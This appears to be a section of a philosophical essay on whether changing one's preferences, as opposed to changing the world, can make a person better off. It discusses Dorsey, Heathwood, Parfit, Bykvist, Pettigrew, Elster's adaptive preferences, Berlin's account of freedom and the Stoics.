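Dale Dorsey thinks it matters whether an agent changes her desires or the world. His *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018) starts from two common ideas, that satisfying our preferences is good for us and that it is prudent to do what is good for us. Together they seem to imply that we have as much reason to change our preferences to match what we already have as to get what we prefer, which most people find hard to believe.

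Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, discusses an example from one of Dorsey's later books. Faith is a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the last set of tests or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer being a pilot on Earth. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent.

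The pill doesn't just end Faith's wish to go into space. It replaces that wish with another one, which she can satisfy by staying where she is. If it left her with no preference about her career, a theory that counts what people get while they still want it would give her nothing for the change, and she would do better to take the tests. The puzzle is therefore mainly about replacing goals. (Antifrustrationists face it for abandoned goals too.)

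### Dorsey's way out

Dorsey separates how well off an act would leave Faith from how much reason she has to do it. He argues that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only because she does the act. Faith will prefer being a pilot only if she takes the pill, so that preference gives her no reason to take it. She already wants to be an astronaut, whatever she does next, so she has a reason to take the tests. Similarly, Marian could make herself want a half-painted wall on Monday night and would then have what she wanted, but her new preference couldn't justify the change that produced it.

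The drawback of this solution is that it can be imprudent for someone to do what would leave her best off. Suppose the pill would make Faith slightly happier with her life than space travel would. On Dorsey's view, she should still refuse the pill.

Heathwood points out that we could favour the tests without accepting this drawback. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a person's future good is whatever she would want now if she foresaw and vividly imagined all the results of everything she could do. If that is right, Faith is better off as an astronaut, because that is the future she now wants more. Sidgwick rejected the view because someone might know all the facts and still want something irrational.

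Heathwood himself thinks Faith has just as much reason to take the pill. He suspects we misjudge the example because most people dislike mind-altering drugs, being an astronaut looks like the greater achievement, and Faith has wanted to be one for years. So he offers a case with none of these features. Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey. He prefers white, but if he thought about it a little longer he would come to prefer grey, though he wouldn't learn anything new. Whichever he picks, he will always be glad he did. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that Riesen should pick white now and that thinking for longer would be a mistake, but Heathwood thinks it doesn't matter what Riesen does.

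He is surely right about Riesen, but I doubt whether the case settles much about Faith.

Riesen probably wants white only as long as he likes it. He most wants a house in a colour he likes, which he will get either way, so he gives up nothing by thinking for longer. Faith, however, may want to go into space whether or not she keeps wanting to, in which case she gives something up by taking the pill.

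Heathwood's last case is harder for Dorsey. Steven is severely depressed and doesn't care what weather he lives in, now or later. Two drugs would cure him completely, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, so obviously he should take the drug that makes him prefer the cold. But he will have that preference only if he takes that drug, so by Dorsey's principle the preference can't count in favour of taking it.

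Dorsey's principle therefore looks too strong, because preferences that depend on a choice do sometimes matter to that choice. But Steven has no existing preference about the weather, so he can fit his desires to the world without giving up anything he wants. Someone could agree with Heathwood about Steven and with Dorsey about Faith.

### The wish or the thing wished for

Whether Marian gains by replacing her goal may depend on what is good about getting what one wants. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about this while discussing preference utilitarianism, which bases the value of outcomes on everyone's preferences. Österberg defends the satisfaction reading, on which the satisfaction of a preference is good in itself. Rabinowicz defends the object reading, on which the thing preferred is good in itself. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*,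 a shorter Swedish version of the paper, uses the example of a rainforest that people want to survive for its own sake. The two readings differ on whether the good is that these people get their wish or that the forest survives.

As long as people want the forest to survive, their preference is satisfied exactly when the forest survives. Once their preferences change, they can have a satisfied preference without the forest, or the forest without a satisfied preference. Suppose Marian stops wanting a blue wall and starts wanting a half-painted one just as much. On the satisfaction reading, she has gained as much as if she had finished the job, since she has a satisfied preference of the same strength. On the object reading, if we go by what she wanted on Monday, she still lacks the good thing, which was a blue wall.

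The second result depends on letting Monday's preference decide what is good on Tuesday. Rabinowicz does something similar for imaginary cases. He thinks that if we want the rainforest to survive even in a world where nobody cares about it, its survival would be good in that world too. But he is concerned with preferences we might have had, not ones we will have later, so applying his view to Marian's Tuesday takes a further step. Without that step, Tuesday's preferences decide what is good on Tuesday, and the half-painted wall is good for Marian on either reading. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, points out that the two readings may agree completely about how well off each person is.

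Rabinowicz's main argument is that people seldom aim at satisfaction as such. Someone curious about the theory of relativity wants to understand it, and she may not care at all about having one more satisfied desire. Adapting an argument from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, he adds that if our only desire were for our desires to be satisfied, we would have no desires to satisfy. So on the satisfaction reading, the things we pursue have no value of their own, but we must go on pursuing them for there to be any satisfaction.

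This helps explain why the pill seems not to give Faith what she wants, which is to go into space. It gives her a match between her career and her wishes, which she never asked for. Van Weelden makes a related point about well-being with the example of Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the satisfaction reading, the good for her is the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him, and she may be indifferent to that combination.

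But the object reading doesn't easily explain why a blue wall would still be good *for Marian* once she no longer likes blue. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) object that Rabinowicz's version of the reading isn't about how well people's lives go. If we preferred a world without conscious beings, that world could be good even though nobody in it had a preference to satisfy. Van Roojen (1996) has the same worry and suggests letting what is good for people vary with what they would want in each situation. That would keep the object reading about people's welfare, but it would also let Marian gain by changing what she wants.

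So the object reading seems to describe Marian's aim on Monday better, but how her life goes later seems to depend more on her later preferences. On Monday she can think that the change would leave her just as well off without getting her what she is trying to get.

### A lifetime's supply

If satisfying a preference is good whatever the preference is for, we could do people a great deal of good by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984), Parfit argues against this conclusion with the example of an addict who wakes every morning wanting another injection and can always have one. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the desire becomes very painful only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour.

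Parfit uses the case to argue against summative theories, which add up desires as differentialism does. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 9 and her standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. She gains 9 − 2 = 7 every day, or 2,555 a year, and her life otherwise goes on as before. A summative theory therefore implies that whoever addicted her benefited her.

A theory revised to ignore any desire that a person would rather not have would imply that great pain isn't bad for someone in agony. She strongly wants the agony to stop, but she would rather not have that desire, because if she didn't mind the sensation it wouldn't be agony.

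Parfit prefers global theories, which count only preferences about one's whole life or a large part of it. The addict would rather not be addicted, both before and after the first injection, so a global theory gives the right answer. It also avoids the conclusion that a long enough life of days barely worth living, each with a few small desires satisfied, is better than fifty wonderful years.

It helps less with Faith, because the pill changes what she wants for her life as a whole. Whether she takes it or becomes an astronaut, she will be glad she did. Parfit considers a small version of this problem, in which he can go to a party or stay home and read *King Lear*, and wouldn't regret either. He suggests comparing how strong the two preferences would be. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading the play gives him the better evening.

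### Choosing for someone with other preferences

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, develops a similar idea for whole lives. On this view, how good a life is for someone depends on how she would feel about it while leading it, not on how she would feel about it while leading a different one. One of his cases shows how much difference this makes. Positive numbers mean that she likes a life, and negative numbers mean that she dislikes it.

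| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

A person may prefer life A to life B whichever one she leads. Yet she may feel neutral about A if she leads it (0) and like B a good deal if she leads it (6). Bykvist compares these two scores and concludes that B is better for her.

On this view, Faith's two lives are equally good if she would like them equally. If the pill made her love flying more than she would ever have loved space, her life as a pilot would be better for her. Bykvist recognises that some of our desires are not conditional on our keeping them. For example, he wants to be honest in the future even if he becomes dishonest and stops caring. But his theory is about well-being, so he can hold that a dishonest life would suit his dishonest self and still have other reasons to avoid it.

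The theory also limits what people can gain from desires that are easy to satisfy. Someone could try to improve her life by cultivating a preference for not having a headache over having one, and then satisfying it every day. Bykvist replies that most of us dislike having a headache but are neutral about not having one, and on this theory only things a person positively favours are good for her. The theory still allows some such gains, since someone could come to love her half-painted wall.

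Bykvist has to compare how much one possible self likes her life with how much another likes hers, which raises the problem of scale again. He replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also sets aside lives in which the person wants nothing, so we can't use his theory to judge how good such a life would be.

Richard Pettigrew also gives weight to the present self's preferences. In his example from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Aneri has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. She now slightly prefers conformity to making her own decisions, and the conservation job would suit her. Police work would frustrate her current preferences, but it would probably change them, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

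Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and combines their values by taking a weighted average. Suppose Aneri would keep her present values if she took the conservation job, and it scores 7 by those values. Police work scores 3 by her present values and 8 by the values she would acquire. If her present self gets weight *w* and her future self gets the rest, police work is worth 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*. That is more than 7 only if *w* is below 0.2, so she should join the police only if her present values get less than a fifth of the weight.

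In a post for the blog Open for Debate (2021), Pettigrew explains that something like a moral duty limits the weights. Aneri's choice will affect her future selves, so she owes them some consideration, and she may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. These duties don't fix exact weights, so two people in Aneri's position could choose differently without either being irrational.

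If Marian only abandons her goal, her Tuesday self has no preference about the wall. If we count that as an abstention, her Monday self's preference decides the matter, and she should finish the wall. But if she replaces the goal, her Tuesday self has a preference too, and it may outweigh the one she had on Monday.

### Sour grapes

Faith could become an astronaut if she chose. Many people change what they want because they have no such choice, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. (Strictly, the fox changes his mind about the grapes and may like sweet ones as much as ever, but Elster is interested in people whose preferences change.)

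Elster distinguishes sour grapes from what he calls character planning. In sour grapes, a person's desires change without her awareness, as a way of easing the discomfort of wanting what she can't have. In character planning, she deliberately sets out to want what she can get. He thinks sour grapes tends to make people think less of what is out of reach, while character planning tends to make them think better of what is available. If it rains all Tuesday, Marian may find herself saying by Wednesday that blue walls are vulgar. Or she may decide to learn to like bare brick, and go out in the evenings to look at the light on it.

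The difference matters to Elster because a society could satisfy its members' preferences by keeping them away from anything better. The fence around the vineyard may still harm the fox even if he no longer wants grapes. Elster suggests that a person's desire can't be due to a lack of alternatives if she was free to do otherwise. By that test, if Faith takes the pill, her new preference isn't sour grapes, since she could have gone into space.

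Luc Bovens (1992) replied that we should ask not only how a preference arose but also whether it fits the person's other preferences and her reasons for them. If Marian still admires every blue wall in the neighbourhood except the one she couldn't finish, something is wrong with her new opinion of it. If she has come to care less about colour in general, her preferences are consistent and not obviously irrational. Donald Bruckner (2009) goes further in defending adaptive preferences. He thinks they are often rational, even when nobody planned them, and judges them by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. After all, most of us have fitted our ambitions to our abilities without noticing, and few of us would want the old ones back.

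Bruckner's test is attractive in ordinary cases, but the process that changed someone's preference may also have changed what she would endorse. A woman who grew up being told that girls don't study may still approve, after careful reflection, of not wanting to study. Bovens's test has a similar weakness, because a person can bring all her preferences into line with a bad situation.

It may help to specify the time from which we are judging. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another. We could then say that the woman had good reason to want an education as a girl, and that her current life may still be better for her, as she now is, than the one she missed.

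None of these tests counts against Marian if the rain makes it impossible to finish the wall. She loses nothing, by Monday's ranking, when she learns to like brick, because a blue wall is no longer an option. Elster's worry applies if she is wrong that the blue wall is impossible, or if somebody else removed the option and could restore it.

### Freedom and closed doors

Isaiah Berlin noticed a parallel problem about freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he described freedom as the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants. He later withdrew this description because it would allow a person to become freer just by wanting less. A tyrant could liberate his subjects by training them not to want anything he had forbidden. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open to someone, whether or not she wants to go through them. On this view, even if Beth's pill stopped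 her minding prison, it wouldn't make her freer, because her cell would still be locked.

Philip Pettit turned this argument against Berlin in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Suppose a doorkeeper can shut any door he likes, and a prisoner flatters him until he leaves them all open. On Berlin's view she is now free, since nobody is in her way. Pettit thinks this is no better than becoming free by adapting one's desires, because in both cases she accommodates herself to someone else's power. On his view, she is free only if the doorkeeper has no such power over her. The two cases don't seem quite alike, since flattery opens the doors and adaptation doesn't, but Pettit thinks she still isn't free because the doors stay open only while the doorkeeper is pleased.

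Berlin's argument about freedom doesn't show that nobody becomes better off by ceasing to want what she can't have. Freedom depends on a person's options, which don't change when her desires do, but how well her life goes could depend on her desires as well. Someone who has stopped minding the trains next door is no freer to have a quiet evening than before, yet she may well be better off. A desire theorist can therefore accept everything Berlin says about the prisoner and still think the pill does the person who takes it some good.

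### The Stoic defence

Berlin also criticized the Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC that taught people to stop desiring whatever they couldn't control. Epictetus, a Stoic who had been a slave, advised his students to want events to happen as they do happen. Berlin compared giving up desires in this way to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off, and thought it was a grand version of sour grapes.

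The Stoics would say that this misses their reason for giving up such desires. They held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Health, money and reputation are worth choosing when we can have them, but a person can live well without them. If they are right, someone who thinks her happiness depends on a blue wall is mistaken about what is good, and losing that desire corrects the mistake. She would have the same reason to correct it if the wall were already blue. The fox changes his mind only about the grapes he can't reach, but a Stoic would take the same view of grapes he already has. A Stoic's preferences could therefore pass both Bovens's test and Bruckner's.

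The Stoics also didn't recommend giving up on everything outside one's control. Cicero reports their comparison with an archer, who does all he can to shoot straight. He aims to hit the target, but his good lies in shooting well, and he still has that if a gust of wind blows the arrow off course. Seneca says that a wise person plans to sail *unless something prevents it*, so that she isn't thwarted if a storm keeps her in port. This is a little like Patty's retreat from hiring a logician to trying to hire one. But Patty wanted the logician all along, while the Stoic thinks that acting well was what mattered from the start.

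The defence works only if its claim about what is good is true, and that claim is hard to accept when applied to other people. A parent whose child dies doesn't seem mistaken to think she has lost something that mattered to her happiness. The Stoics accepted that she is mistaken. They could add that a Stoic parent would take just as much care of the child while it was alive, since looking after one's children is part of acting well.

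For the same reason, Stoicism doesn't justify abandoning the wall on a whim. If rain stops Marian on Tuesday, she can put down her brush without regret because she has painted as well as she could. But if the day is fine and she has good reason to finish, a Stoic would expect her to paint.
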